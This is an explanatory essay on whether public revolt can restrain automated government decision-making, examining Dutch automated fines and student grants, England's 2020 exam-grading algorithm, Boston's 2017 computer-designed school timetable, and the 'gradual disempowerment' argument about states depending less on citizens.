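# Populist backlash as a check on AI-run government

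## How popular revolt could restrain AI-run administration, and how it could fail

Governments use software to assess benefit claims, grade exams, issue fines and choose which taxpayers to audit. An automated decision system is software, from a fixed formula to a modern AI model, that makes or largely determines an official decision about a person. Using one is a form of delegation, in which officials or elected politicians hand a decision they used to make to another body or to a machine. One faulty rule in such a system can harm thousands of people at once, which sometimes provokes a backlash, meaning organized or widespread public opposition that aims to undo a decision or a system. In England in August 2020, a backlash led officials to abandon an exam-grading algorithm in four days. Victims of automated welfare enforcement in Australia and the Netherlands have waited far longer for their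 governments to remedy the harm.

Such episodes encourage the hope that if AI takes over too many government decisions, or makes them badly, voters will revolt and politicians will have to take the decisions back. This hope fits a common view of populism. In *Beyond binaries*, NIESR, a British economic research institute, describes populism as both a backlash against policy made by experts and an attempt to correct its worst excesses, such as soaring inequality. NIESR adds that populists fail to give people a greater share of power, which is a reason to also consider what follows a revolt.

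### Degrees of delegation

Dutch speeding fines are a simple example. Until 1990 a police officer stopped the car, spoke to the driver and decided whether a warning was enough. If the driver refused to pay a fine, a prosecutor reviewed the case, and then a judge did. Under the new system, a camera photographs the number plate, police staff enter the data, and a central collection agency's computers issue the fines. No official considers the case unless the driver appeals. The fine for a given excess speed is fixed, whatever the circumstances. The new law no longer allows a prosecutor to reduce the fine for a driver who proves that a traffic sign was missing.

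In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) discuss these fines alongside the history of Dutch student grants, which went through three degrees of delegation in about thirty years.

At the lowest degree of automation, the system advises. By the early 1980s, a computer proposed a decision on each grant application and an officer accepted or rejected it. Officers were still formally responsible, but according to Bovens and Zouridis they did little more than press a button to agree. A computer can therefore be described as only advising even when no person is really deciding.

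The next degree is a system that makes decisions people can appeal. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in students' forms, and the computer made and printed the decision. A person assessed the application only if the student formally objected.

Finally, a system can run the whole process. By the early 2000s the grants agency was building software that would take data directly from applicants and other authorities, apply the rules and issue the result. Its remaining staff would design and maintain systems, manage production or answer questions. A student could still object and reach an official. But the agency no longer had its old case officers, who knew how to make the decisions themselves, and anyone who wanted to switch the system off would have had to find people who could do that work.

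Official definitions of automated decision-making differ. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts a decision as partly automated even when the software only gives a score or summary to an officer who makes the final decision. The guide covers simple rules as well as generative AI, but it excludes software that applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, on the ground that this replaces no human judgment. A camera fine with a fixed tariff might fall outside the directive for the same reason, even if the driver was fined where a sign was missing.

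Automation also moves discretion instead of abolishing it. Someone has to decide what a vague term in the law means before a computer can apply it, and Bovens and Zouridis argue that system designers, legal staff and IT experts now make policy as counter clerks once did. The designers of the student grant system built one reading of the travel-expense rules into the software, and an administrative court rejected that reading. A student in the 1950s who thought a decision unjust could at least find out which official had made it, whereas very few citizens could name the people who write an agency's decision rules.

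### Technocracy and populism

Technocracy is rule justified by expertise instead of by election or popular consent. Populists claim to speak for the people against a corrupt or self-serving elite. In *The Populist Zeitgeist*, the political scientist Cas Mudde (2004) defined populism as an ideology that splits society into two homogeneous and hostile camps, "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite", and holds that politics should express the people's general will. He calls it a thin ideology, meaning that it has few ideas of its own and can be combined with socialism, nationalism or ecologism.

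The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller adds a further condition in *Populism and Technocracy in Twenty-First-Century Europe*, an essay for Aspen Institute Central Europe. Populists claim that they alone represent the people. Attacking an elite is not enough, since otherwise everyone with a serious complaint about the government would be a populist. By Müller's test, parents who march against a grading algorithm are not populists, but a party leader who tells them that only her movement speaks for real families, and that anyone who disagrees belongs to the elite, probably is. A popular backlash can therefore become populist even if it did not start that way.

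Caramani (2017), in *Will vs. Reason*, compared populism and technocracy with party government and found that the two share a good deal, although they can look like opposites. Under party government, parties gather society's many conflicting interests into rival programmes, compete for votes, compromise with each other and answer to voters at the next election. Populists and technocrats reject most of this. Both believe that a society has a single common interest, which somebody can discover without bargaining. They therefore treat competing interests as a distraction, and see parties and parliaments as distorting the link between the people and their rulers.

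Technocrats and populists also both have little use for accountability. Technocrats think voters lack the knowledge to judge the results. A populist leader claims to be one with the people, so by punishing the leader they would be punishing themselves. Courts, procedures and minority rights then look like obstacles to the common good.

Populists and technocrats disagree about how to find the common good. Populists look to the will of the people, although in practice, as Caramani points out, the leader usually interprets that will and often shapes it. Technocrats look to reason and scientific method. People are supposed to trust populists because "they are like us" and technocrats because "they are not like us". Populists see their opponents as corrupt and technocrats see theirs as irrational, so neither sees much point in negotiating.

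These are ideal types, and real politicians mix them. Mudde observed that populists do not have to oppose technocratic measures, especially if the measures help remove established politicians. His main example is Social Credit, a Canadian movement that wanted the people to set the broad direction of policy and experts to work out how to implement it. He found that Silvio Berlusconi in Italy and Pim Fortuyn in the Netherlands similarly trusted experts and distrusted politicians. Müller mentions the Czech businessman Andrej Babiš, who proposed running the country as a firm with voters as its shareholders.

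Mudde and Müller were writing about experts and managers, but their points extend easily to AI, and in one respect machines suit a populist better. An expert has a career, colleagues and opinions, and may well belong to the class of people the populist is attacking. Software is easy to present as having none of these. The old Dutch grants office shows why replacing officials with software might appeal to people. Officials there could give a girl a smaller grant because she could sew her own clothes, and the head of the department refused students he saw arriving by car. A computer does neither of these things. Somebody who believes that officials are biased, lazy or disloyal could sincerely regard their replacement by software as a victory for the people, and overlook the designers who have taken over the officials' discretion. Anger at government therefore does not reliably turn into anger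 at automated government, and may lead to more automation.

### How a revolt would work, step by step

For public anger to restrain an automated system, people have to see the harm and blame someone for it, opponents have to organize, officeholders have to fear the consequences of keeping the system, and the government then has to withdraw it. If any of these steps doesn't happen, the system can keep running.

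Wrong fines and benefit decisions are hard for the public to notice because they arrive one letter at a time, and a person who receives one may think the mistake is their own. Agencies can make this worse by being hard to contact. When the Dutch collection agency began its work, the prevailing view was that citizens should not be able to contact it at all, and its penalty notices carried no telephone number. Harm is much easier to see when it affects a large group on the same day and its members can compare results.

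Blame is also hard to assign, because responsibility for an automated decision is spread among the legislators who wrote the law, the minister who approved the system, the agency that runs it and the people who built it. Populists have already chosen a culprit, which helps a movement form, but that culprit may have had nothing to do with the fault. A government may be able to appease the movement by dismissing a civil servant or a contractor while keeping the software.

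Then people have to act together. Mudde notes that the public that populists appeal to generally waits for a leader to mobilize it. Without a leader, or a union, newspaper or group of lawyers doing similar work, disillusion may not lead to collective action. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) sketches how trust in an automated welfare system could break down, with opposite possible results. Citizens may demand an end to the whole system, as in the public reaction to SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. Or they may retreat into resignation and scattered acts of resistance, while the administration unites against criticism.

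Officeholders back down when they expect persisting to hurt them more than retreating. In a democracy the obvious risk is losing votes, but people can also strike, refuse to pay or overload the appeals system, and officials can refuse to carry out instructions. Party politicians are fairly vulnerable to these pressures. A ruler who claims to embody the people, or to know better than they do, has less reason to treat a protest as information.

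A government that yields to its critics may not make the change they wanted. By the mid-1990s Dutch students had many complaints about the automated grants office, and its staff disliked work that had become like a conveyor belt. Management responded with a reorganization and a new computer system that automated the work further and removed most of the remaining clerks. This was dissatisfaction rather than a revolt, so it is weak evidence of what a mass movement would achieve. Still, a government accused of running an unjust system can nearly always respond by offering to fix it, and that is often the cheaper response. Reversal, in which the government withdraws the automated decision or system, is a more demanding outcome. Redress, which means repayment, compensation or correction for the people already harmed, is separate from reversal and can take many years even when the government stops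 the system quickly.

### The argument that revolt will lose its force

All of this assumes that officeholders have something to fear from the public. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) questions whether that will last. It argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, without any sudden seizure of power by machines.

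Elections give governments a reason to respond to citizens, but Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the state's dependence on its people may matter more. A government needs taxes, and so has an interest in a productive and educated population. It needs workers for its offices, and soldiers and police for its defence. It also needs most people to obey most laws willingly, because it cannot coerce everyone all the time. Even a dictator has to staff a security service with human beings, who have families among the governed and who may refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. The paper draws on the historian Charles Tilly, who traced the growth of more inclusive and responsive states partly to their reliance on their citizens.

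AI could make governments less dependent on their people for tax revenue, administration and security. If AI systems do much of the work in an economy, much of the tax revenue will come from their output and less from wages. If software does the administration, a government needs fewer clerks, who could resign in protest. Surveillance systems and autonomous weapons could do part of the work of police officers and soldiers. Governments would have ordinary reasons to adopt these systems, including lower costs, more predictable administration and fear of falling behind rival states.

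Kulveit and colleagues see a partial precedent in rentier states, which rely more on external income, such as oil revenue, than on taxing their own people. They argue that citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and that the government can use its income to keep the loyalty of the groups that matter most to it, such as the army and the social elite. A state that lived on the profits of AI might be in a similar position. Redistribution might not help, because if citizens came to depend on payments from a state that no longer depended on their taxes, the state would gain leverage over them.

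*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) also uses the comparison, to argue that governments should tax AI early, before they lose the incentive to care for their citizens. It overstates its case when it describes most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, since both countries are fairly prosperous by world standards. What their citizens mostly lack is a say in government. This is closer to the concern of Kulveit and colleagues that a state can look after people quite well without having to listen to them.

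The analogy with oil states could overstate or understate the risk. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and stayed democratic as it grew rich, so the source of a state's income does not alone determine whether it remains a democracy. Countries that have working courts, parties and newspapers when they automate may keep them. But every oil state so far has still needed human police, soldiers and officials. A state that could do without them would depend less on its people than any rentier state has, and it would have no historical precedent.

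The outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe could look fairly normal from outside. Elections would go on and politicians would formally decide, but they would rely on AI systems to advise them on what laws to pass, draft those laws, and even explain the existing ones. Public consultations and protests would continue but have less effect, because the state would no longer need much cooperation from the people protesting. Protests might also become harder to organize, since a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it could put pressure on anybody. The chain from harm to withdrawal would then break in two places, because opponents could not organize and officeholders who no longer depended on them would not fear the consequences of ignoring them.

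This is an argument rather than a measured result. Most of its claims about AI-run states are about what "might" or "could" happen. Kulveit and colleagues list measuring human influence as future work, noting that there is often no outside reference point to measure it against. They also give no date by which a government could ignore its taxpayers. Present governments still depend largely on taxes from people and employ people to run their offices and police their streets. A successful revolt today is therefore compatible with the thesis, and so is a failed one, since revolts failed long before computers existed. Stronger evidence would be a pattern over time in which comparable protests achieve less against governments that have automated more.

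### Four questions to ask of any revolt

Whether a revolt worked as a check depends on whether it came in time, whether a workable human alternative existed, whether anyone could direct it, and who held power afterwards.

Timing matters because harm accumulates while a system runs. A university place lost in August may be recoverable in the same month, but a family that has spent years repaying a debt it never owed cannot get those years back, whatever compensation it later receives. Timing also matters over the longer term, because each year of automation tends to leave fewer people who remember how to do the work by hand.

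When a government withdraws an automated system, it needs a working alternative, or fallback, which is usually human judgment. Teachers who know their pupils are a fallback for a grading algorithm. A benefits agency that has dismissed its caseworkers may have no fallback, and a minister who wants to satisfy the protesters may have to choose between keeping the bad system and making no payments at all. Such an agency lacks administrative competence, meaning the staff, skills, records and routines it needs to do the job without the software.

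Steering a backlash means weakening it, or turning it toward another target, by shaping what people see, hear or believe. Politicians and newspapers have long done this, and AI may make it cheaper and more precise. People can then revolt sincerely and in large numbers without threatening the system that caused their grievance.

The easiest question to neglect is who controls the decisions after an AI system is withdrawn, because the withdrawal seems to settle the matter. Control may return to officials who answer to a legislature, or stay with the same ministry, which then buys a better product. It may also pass to a leader who won office on public anger and has no more regard for courts and parliaments than the technocrats had, in which case the public would still not have regained control.

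## England's exam-grading algorithm, 2020

Most English students who want to go to university take A levels at 18, usually in three subjects. Grades run from A* to E, with a U for a fail, and most university offers depend on them. Students take GCSE exams two years earlier. On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the COVID-19 pandemic, although Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had advised that the best option was to hold them with social distancing. Ofqual then had to find a way to grade students without exams.

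It asked teachers to give each student the grade they would most likely have achieved, which it called a centre assessment grade, or CAG (a centre is a school or college). It also asked them to rank their students in each subject from strongest to weakest. In early June schools submitted more than five million grades and rankings.

The teachers' grades were far higher than the results of any normal year. If Ofqual had accepted them, the share of A* grades at A level would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share of grades at A or above from 25.2% to 37.7%. These figures come from Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), an interim report published on the day of the A level results. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how their students would do on a good day. Every year some students have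 a bad day, but teachers cannot know in advance which ones, so the grades can be much too high overall even when each one is reasonable and no teacher has cheated.

Ofqual had two reasons not to accept teachers' grades. Ministers had directed it to keep national results similar to those of earlier years as far as possible. It also feared that, because there was no time to train teachers to a common standard, students at schools that graded strictly would lose university places to students at more generous ones.

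### How the model produced a grade

Ofqual used the Direct Centre Performance model, a fixed statistical formula. Research suggested that teachers are better at ranking students than at predicting their grades, so for most classes Ofqual used the teachers' rankings but not their predicted grades. The model used a school's past results to set how many of each grade its students could receive, then assigned those grades in the order the teachers had ranked the students.

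The past results covered three years of A levels in the same subject at the same school. Ofqual then adjusted them in case the 2020 students were stronger or weaker than earlier ones. It sorted students across the country into ten bands by their average GCSE score and worked out what share of each band had got each A level grade. In one of its illustrations, 36.1% of students in the top band got an A*, compared with 9.2% in the next band. Ofqual could then apply these shares to a school's past and present students to estimate how much the results ought to change.

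For each grade, the formula was:

P = (1 − r)C + r(C + q − p)

- C is the share of the school's past students who reached that grade or better.
- p is the share of those past students who would have reached it if they had followed the national pattern for people with their GCSE results.
- q is the share of this year's students who would reach it on the same assumption.
- r is the share of students whose GCSE results Ofqual could match to them. Ofqual worked this out separately for past and present students and used the lower figure.
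- P is the share of this year's students who get that grade or better.

The formula simplifies to C + r(q − p), where C is the school's past result and r(q − p) adjusts for the change in its intake. If Ofqual could not match any students to their GCSE results, r was zero and the school got its past results again.

Take a class of 20 at a school where 10% of past students got an A*, so C = 0.10. This year's group has slightly better GCSE results, and the national pattern implies A* grades for 14% of them (q = 0.14), compared with 12% of their predecessors (p = 0.12). Ofqual can match only half the students to their GCSE results, so r = 0.5. Then:

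P = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × (0.10 + 0.14 − 0.12) = 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11

Eleven per cent of 20 is 2.2, so the class gets about two A* grades, which go to the top two students in the ranking. The calculation doesn't use the teachers' own grades, so the class would get two A* grades whether its teachers had proposed two or ten.

The same arithmetic applied at the bottom of the class. Ofqual worked through an example of a school with 35 students, where four of 89 past students had failed the subject. The formula gave a pass to 96.9% of the new class, or 34 students, so the student ranked last got a U, a failing grade. This would happen even if the student's teachers were confident of a pass, because the school's past results meant that someone had to fail.

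These grades were still provisional. Exam boards converted each student's position into a notional mark and set national grade boundaries for each subject, which could move borderline students up or down.

Ofqual treated small classes differently because a few past results don't reliably predict how the next few students will do. It measured the size of a group by the harmonic mean of the 2020 entry and the past entries, an average that lies closer to the smaller number. Ofqual used the teachers' grades if the result was below 5, the formula alone if it was above 15, and a blend of the two in between. A school with 8 students in 2020 and 24 over the previous three years has a harmonic mean of 12, which gave the teachers' grades a weight of 30% and the formula 70%. The class of 20 in the earlier example would be graded by the formula alone if the school had entered, say, 60 students in the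 past.

### Whether the model was accurate and fair

Ofqual tested the model by using it to predict 2019 grades and comparing the predictions with the real exam results. The model predicted exactly the right grade for 68% of students in history, 61% in maths, 50% in French and 27% in Italian. Among schools with at least ten students in the subject, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade in 51 of 55 subjects. Ofqual argued that this accuracy was broadly comparable to that of ordinary marking, since examiners also disagree about which grade a paper deserves.

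Even these modest figures overstate the model's accuracy, because they assume that teachers would rank their students perfectly. A student can also lose a university place over an error of one grade, and some errors were larger. In maths, the test put 3.9% of about 84,000 students, or roughly 3,300 people, at least two grades from their real result. The comparison with marking is also weaker than it looks, because a student who gets a harsh examiner can ask another to look at the paper, and in 2020 there was no paper to look at.

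Ofqual then checked whether the model had disadvantaged particular groups by comparing the gaps between them in 2020 with those in 2018 and 2019. It found no evidence of bias, and the figures mostly support this. The share of entries graded A or better rose from 20.0% in 2019 to 21.0% in 2020 for students from the poorest third of neighbourhoods, and from 27.6% to 28.3% for those from the richest third. The gap between students eligible for free school meals and other students grew by about a point, but it had also changed by more than half a point the year before. After Ofqual controlled for other characteristics, the only change it considered large enough to matter was that boys lost a small lead over comparable girls.

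However, a model that copies each school's past results will tend to reproduce past gaps between groups, so it was likely to pass this test. Ofqual said it did not intend to reduce existing inequalities, only to avoid adding to them. Averages for large groups also cannot show whether one person was treated unfairly. An outstanding student at a school that had never produced an A* could be ranked first and still have no A* available. Before the results came out, the exam board OCR reportedly warned the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, about such cases, including students much better than a weak group the year before. Ofqual reportedly assured him that appeals would correct them.

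Critics also compared the results with the teachers' grades and argued that the model had treated poorer students worse. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) gives them only partial support. Between the teachers' grades and the final ones, the share of entries at C or above fell by 10.4 percentage points for the poorest third of students and 8.3 points for the richest third. The share at A* fell more for the richest third, by 5.9 points compared with 4.2 for the poorest. Ofqual added that teachers tend to overestimate disadvantaged students more, and that richer students' grades had less room for exaggeration. A bigger reduction therefore doesn't prove unfair treatment.

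The complaint about small classes was stronger. In German, about 70% of schools had groups small enough to keep their teachers' grades, and the national share of students with an A or better was 15.8 percentage points above Ofqual's own prediction. In maths, where only 9% of schools had such groups, the excess was 0.4 points. Ofqual had expected some inflation and could have offset it by lowering grades in large classes, but it decided that this would punish students for the generosity of other students' teachers. Students in large classes therefore lost nothing directly, but they had to compete for university places with students whose grades were inflated.

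Small classes are common in private schools, while state colleges often teach A levels to large groups. The share of entries with an A or better rose by 4.7 points at private schools but by only 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual said that results had improved at every type of school and that such differences also occur in a typical year. The second claim is hard to accept because, in Ofqual's own table, the changes at the five main types of school differed by at most 0.8 points in 2019 but by as much as 4.4 points in 2020.

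### From results day to reversal

Scotland went through the same sequence first. Its exam authority published results on 4 August after lowering about a quarter of teachers' grades. Students and teachers objected, and on 10 August the first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, apologized. The next day her government accepted the teachers' grades, and the authority later said it would issue 75,000 new certificates.

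English students received their A level results on Thursday 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, about 281,000, and raised only 2.2%. Most of the lowered grades fell by one grade, but about 25,000 fell by two or more. National results were better than the year before, with 27.6% of grades at A or above, but this did not console students who had just lost a university place.

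Students and teachers protested, and critics pointed to the gains at private schools. Some students and the Good Law Project, a campaign group that brings court cases, began legal action. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the results "robust and dependable". On 15 August Williamson promised "no U-turn, no change" and said that Scotland's decision would cause rampant grade inflation. He suggested that schools appeal quickly for students whose grades were wrong.

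This offer did not address the main complaint. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) describes an appeals process for schools that suspected an error in allocating grades or in the data behind the model. A good student at a school with poor past results might have no such error to report, because the data were right and the formula had worked as Ofqual intended. The government also abruptly withdrew a procedure for challenging the calculated grades, a decision that Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, later attributed to Williamson.

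On Monday 17 August Ofqual and Williamson backed down and agreed that students would receive their teachers' grades, or the model's grade where it was higher. The same rule would apply to the GCSE results due that Thursday. Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, resigned on 25 August. Three days later Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant at the education department, stood down. Williamson stayed, and critics accused the government of scapegoating its officials. Johnson told the national COVID-19 inquiry in October 2025 that he had considered sacking Williamson.

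The public had forced the government to drop the algorithm without changing who was in charge. The minister who had overseen the policy, and had defended the results two days before abandoning them, could still decide what would happen to exams the following year.

### Why the government could retreat so quickly

The harm was easy to see because hundreds of thousands of students opened their results on the same morning. Schools were then free to disclose the teachers' grades, which they had kept confidential, so students could find out exactly how many grades the model had lowered their results by. Few people who receive a wrong benefit decision have such a clear record of what a human would have decided.

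People could also easily tell whom to blame. Ofqual had designed the model, but Williamson was the responsible minister and had publicly insisted on keeping it. He had little time, because universities were filling their courses and a correction in October would have been too late for many applicants. Scotland's retreat weakened his position, because English students could now point to Scottish students their age who were applying to some of the same universities with the grades their teachers had given them.

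Above all, the government had an alternative ready. The teachers' grades had been on file since June, so the government could announce the change without designing a new system, hiring staff or reassessing any work. Students kept the higher of the two grades, so the reversal lowered nobody's grade. Ministers could therefore satisfy the protesters without creating an equally visible group of losers.

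The fallback of giving everyone their teachers' grades could not help students who had none. People who studied at home or were retaking exams could get a grade only if a school knew their work well enough to judge it. By one estimate, more than 20,000 of them risked getting no grade at all.

### What the reversal cost

The immediate harm was grade inflation, which Ofqual had set out to prevent. The share of A level grades at A or above rose by more than 12 percentage points in a year, the largest increase in at least two decades. High grades became less useful for telling applicants apart, and students with grades from earlier exams had to compete with people who had been graded more generously.

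Universities could not adjust as easily, because they had already filled many courses using the model's grades when about 15,000 more students were found to have met the conditions of their first-choice offers. Some popular universities did not have space for them all. Durham offered money and a choice of accommodation to students who agreed to wait a year.

The change also disrupted vocational qualifications, which had not been the main focus of the protests. The exam board Pearson withdrew and reassessed about 250,000 results it had already issued for qualifications at the same level as A levels. Around 200,000 students taking lower-level courses learned hours before their results were due that they would have to wait.

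It is harder to say how fair the teachers' grades were. Stratton and colleagues found that they were about half a grade higher on average than the exam results of 2018 and 2019, at both GCSE and A level. But the kinds of students who did well had hardly changed. Earlier attainment was still by far the best predictor of a student's grade, and all the other student and school characteristics in the study together explained less than 1% of the variation at A level. Students in the most deprived areas gained slightly more than others, perhaps because their grades had more room to rise.

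This is good evidence against the fear that teachers would favour some social groups on a large scale. It is weaker evidence against Ofqual's worry that individual schools would apply different standards, because a cautious school and a generous one can be of the same type and have similar students, and an average would hide the difference between them. The researchers also could not check whether a particular grade was right, since no student had taken the exam it was meant to predict. They found that leniency varied by subject, and the largest increases tended to be in practical and expressive subjects where coursework counts for more.

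They also found that teachers' grades had risen slightly more at independent schools than elsewhere, slightly more in small classes, and somewhat less at sixth-form colleges. These differences were small, but they ran in the same direction as those that had helped to discredit the algorithm, so the teachers' grades that replaced its results already contained part of the pattern that had angered protesters.

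## Boston's school start times, 2017

In December 2017, angry parents forced Boston's school district to abandon a timetable designed by computer. The district could only go back to its old timetable, which suited some families much better than others. English ministers had a painless alternative when they dropped the exam algorithm after four days, because they could let students keep the higher of two grades.

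Boston's 125 public schools share buses, and each bus serves one school and then another, so the schools cannot all start at once. In 1990 the city divided them into three groups, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, and ruled that the groups would swap times every five years. It never enforced the swaps, and most schools kept their 1990 times. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) recounts this history and was written by the researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who designed the new timetable.

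By 2017, 74% of Boston's high school students started before 8:00. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends 8:30 or later, because puberty shifts the body clock and makes it hard for teenagers to fall asleep early. Meanwhile, many schools had lengthened their day, and a third of elementary school pupils finished after 4:00, which could mean walking home in the dark.

In 2007, when most of its high schools opened at 7:20, the district let ten of them try later hours (Gewertz, 2007, *Teaching A National Roundup*). Changing every school's hours was much harder, because staff planned the bus routes by hand and could not work out what a new timetable would cost. Transport already took more than a tenth of the district's $1 billion budget.

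### How the researchers built a timetable

The MIT team began with only the bus routes. Its program assigned each child to a stop near home, joined the stops into trips, and linked trips for different schools so that one bus could run several in a morning. It kept more than one possible set of routes for each school, because the best set for one school may fit badly with the routes for others. The program's plan used 530 buses, compared with 650 in the district's manual plan. The district cautiously removed only 50 in the first year, which saved about $5 million without lengthening the average ride.

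The team then let the start times vary too. To avoid replanning every route for each possible timetable, it scored how well pairs of trips fitted together. A pair scored −1 if a bus could begin the second trip as soon as it finished the first, and the score rose to 0 as the gap between them approached a set limit. The sum of these scores, plus a term to spread start times across the morning, gave a rough measure of transport costs. The program took a timetable, found better times for a few schools while holding the rest fixed, and repeated this with other schools until it found no more improvements.

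Transport was only one of several goals, which the program combined into a weighted sum:

Total = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + w₃C₃ + …

Each C measures how badly a timetable does on one goal, such as avoiding early starts for teenagers, and each w is that goal's weight. The program searched for the timetable with the lowest total. According to Bertsimas and colleagues, the school district chose both the goals and the weights. After consulting the public, it chose later high school starts, fewer late finishes for young children, priority for schools with many special education students, and savings to spend in classrooms. It also wanted the result to be equitable.

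The weights can change a school's start time. Suppose an elementary school could stay at 8:30 or move to 7:15, and lower scores are better. For transport, 8:30 scores 3 and 7:15 scores 1, while the disruption of moving scores 4. If disruption has a weight of zero, the totals are 3 for staying and 1 for moving, so the school moves. If disruption has the same weight as transport, moving scores 5 and the school stays at 8:30.

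The researchers' technical appendix lists limiting changes to current start times among the goals they explored with the district, but the district did not adopt it as one of its main goals.

The district did survey parents and staff, who rated each start time from 1 to 7. Most preferred a start between 8:00 and 8:30. But parents disagreed widely even within a single school, and the researchers found that a small rise in average satisfaction could require dozens more buses. The district therefore stopped trying to maximize satisfaction and concentrated on its broader goals. This was reasonable, but parents who disagree about the ideal start time may still agree that moving their school's start time by two hours is a bad idea, and a survey about preferred times would not reveal this.

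The team used software to examine tens of thousands of trade-offs and advise the district, whose officials picked one timetable.

### Who would have gained

The new timetable would have changed the hours of about 105 schools, or 84% of the total, according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), an explainer on Boston.com. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 a.m. would have fallen from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 p.m. from 33% to 15%. Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that up to $18 million would be available for classrooms. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) gives a lower figure for the possible savings, up to $15 million a year.

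Among teenagers, the plan would probably have helped poorer students most. They were more likely than better-off students to start school before 7:30, and almost nobody would have started that early under the new timetable.

The plan was less attractive for younger children, since it would have made early starts more equal across racial groups by making them more common in each. According to figures that Superintendent Tommy Chang presented to parents, 10% of white elementary pupils started before 8:00, compared with 31% of Black pupils and 27% of Latino pupils. WGBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes For Elementary Students* (2017) reported that just under half of each group would start that early under the new plan.

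Chang could still argue that fewer young children would get home late. But he and members of the School Committee, the district's governing board, acknowledged that there was little research on how such early starts affect young children's education.

### Sixteen days in December

The School Committee approved the policy unanimously on Wednesday 6 December. Many parents first saw their school's new hours the following night. Seventeen schools, mostly for younger children, would open at least two hours earlier. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that opponents posted a petition that night and that it had more than 4,500 signatures by Sunday morning. The petition later reached nearly 9,000 signatures.

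Most objections were about work and childcare. The Mendell Elementary School would finish at 1:55 instead of 4:10, and one father there, a lawyer, expected to pay thousands of dollars more for after-school care. A single mother of five told the School Committee that she already could not afford after-school programs.

Under the new schedule, the Henderson School, which teaches disabled children alongside others, would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30, although the district had promised to make exceptions for schools with many medically fragile students. One Henderson family needed almost two hours to leave the house with a three-year-old who used a feeding tube. A mother at the school asked whether anybody had considered taking the school out of the calculation. The district's website suggested ways to cope with the new hours, including transferring to another school, but did not offer to adjust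 any individual school's start time.

A week after the vote, more than 80 people signed up to complain at a School Committee meeting, and some of the audience jeered Chang as he defended the plan. Five city councillors, including the council's president and later mayor, Michelle Wu, asked the district to reconsider. Wu said that no school's start time should move by more than an hour in a year, and threatened to vote against the school budget. On 15 December Chang paused the plan and announced ten public meetings. On 22 December, sixteen days after the vote, he withdrew it.

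In his letter to families, which the Dorchester Reporter printed in full in *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, Chang maintained that the schedule would have met the district's academic goals but conceded that it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The revolt succeeded before any child had attended school under the new hours, which were due to begin the following autumn.

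### A rejected imposition or a defended privilege

Boston Public Schools had been consulting for more than a year, so it would have disputed the reading that parents rightly rejected a plan officials had made without them. *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), the district's presentation to the School Committee, reported that it had engaged about 20,000 people, but roughly half of these were website views. The more substantial part was a survey that reached 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff, along with 17 events attended by just over 300 people.

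These people had mostly discussed general goals and preferred hours. Parents can easily support more sleep for teenagers and less spending on buses until they learn that their own five-year-old must be at school by 7:15. The survey also had a lower response rate at schools with more disadvantaged students. Bertsimas and colleagues say the survey could not show whether richer and poorer households wanted different hours for their younger children because of their work schedules. The district therefore adopted the plan without good evidence on the question that parents then raised.

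Another reading is that better-off families organized to protect a timetable that already favoured them. Elementary schools started later on average in wealthier neighbourhoods, with a correlation of 0.78 between start time and household income, and white children were the least likely to have to start before 8:00. Joi Ito, who then ran the MIT Media Lab, had co-written a newspaper article criticizing the plan. The MIT researchers later showed him a photograph of the protesting parents, nearly all of whom were white, although white families made up only about 15% of the district's public school population. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito writes that he came to think the revolt had killed a plan that was better for most people.

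WGBH's reporter also described the parents at the School Committee meeting as mostly white, so the photograph was probably not a fluke. But the photograph came from people whose work the protesters had defeated. An evening meeting is also a poor sample of opinion, because parents who work late or cannot find a babysitter are less likely to attend. Nobody appears to have surveyed the people who signed the petition.

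Groups that had no reason to protect white families' advantages also opposed the changes. The Boston branch of the NAACP joined two other groups in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*. They argued that parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with inflexible hours, so the same early finish would hurt them more. They also calculated that more than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils would start before 8:00 or after 9:00, the times parents liked least. The Boston Teachers Union reported that parents and students working with the Boston Education Justice Alliance, a campaign group, called the changes a severe hardship for some families.

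A coalition explains the evidence better than either reading alone. White parents were probably overrepresented among those who turned up, and some of them stood to lose convenient school hours. But their complaint about childcare was valid, and it applied even more to poorer families.

The people who stood to gain most from the plan were much less visible. Many high school students and their parents celebrated the new times online but did not fill a meeting to defend them. Their absence may be weak evidence of how strongly they felt, since the School Committee had already approved what they wanted and they had only two weeks to notice that it was in danger.

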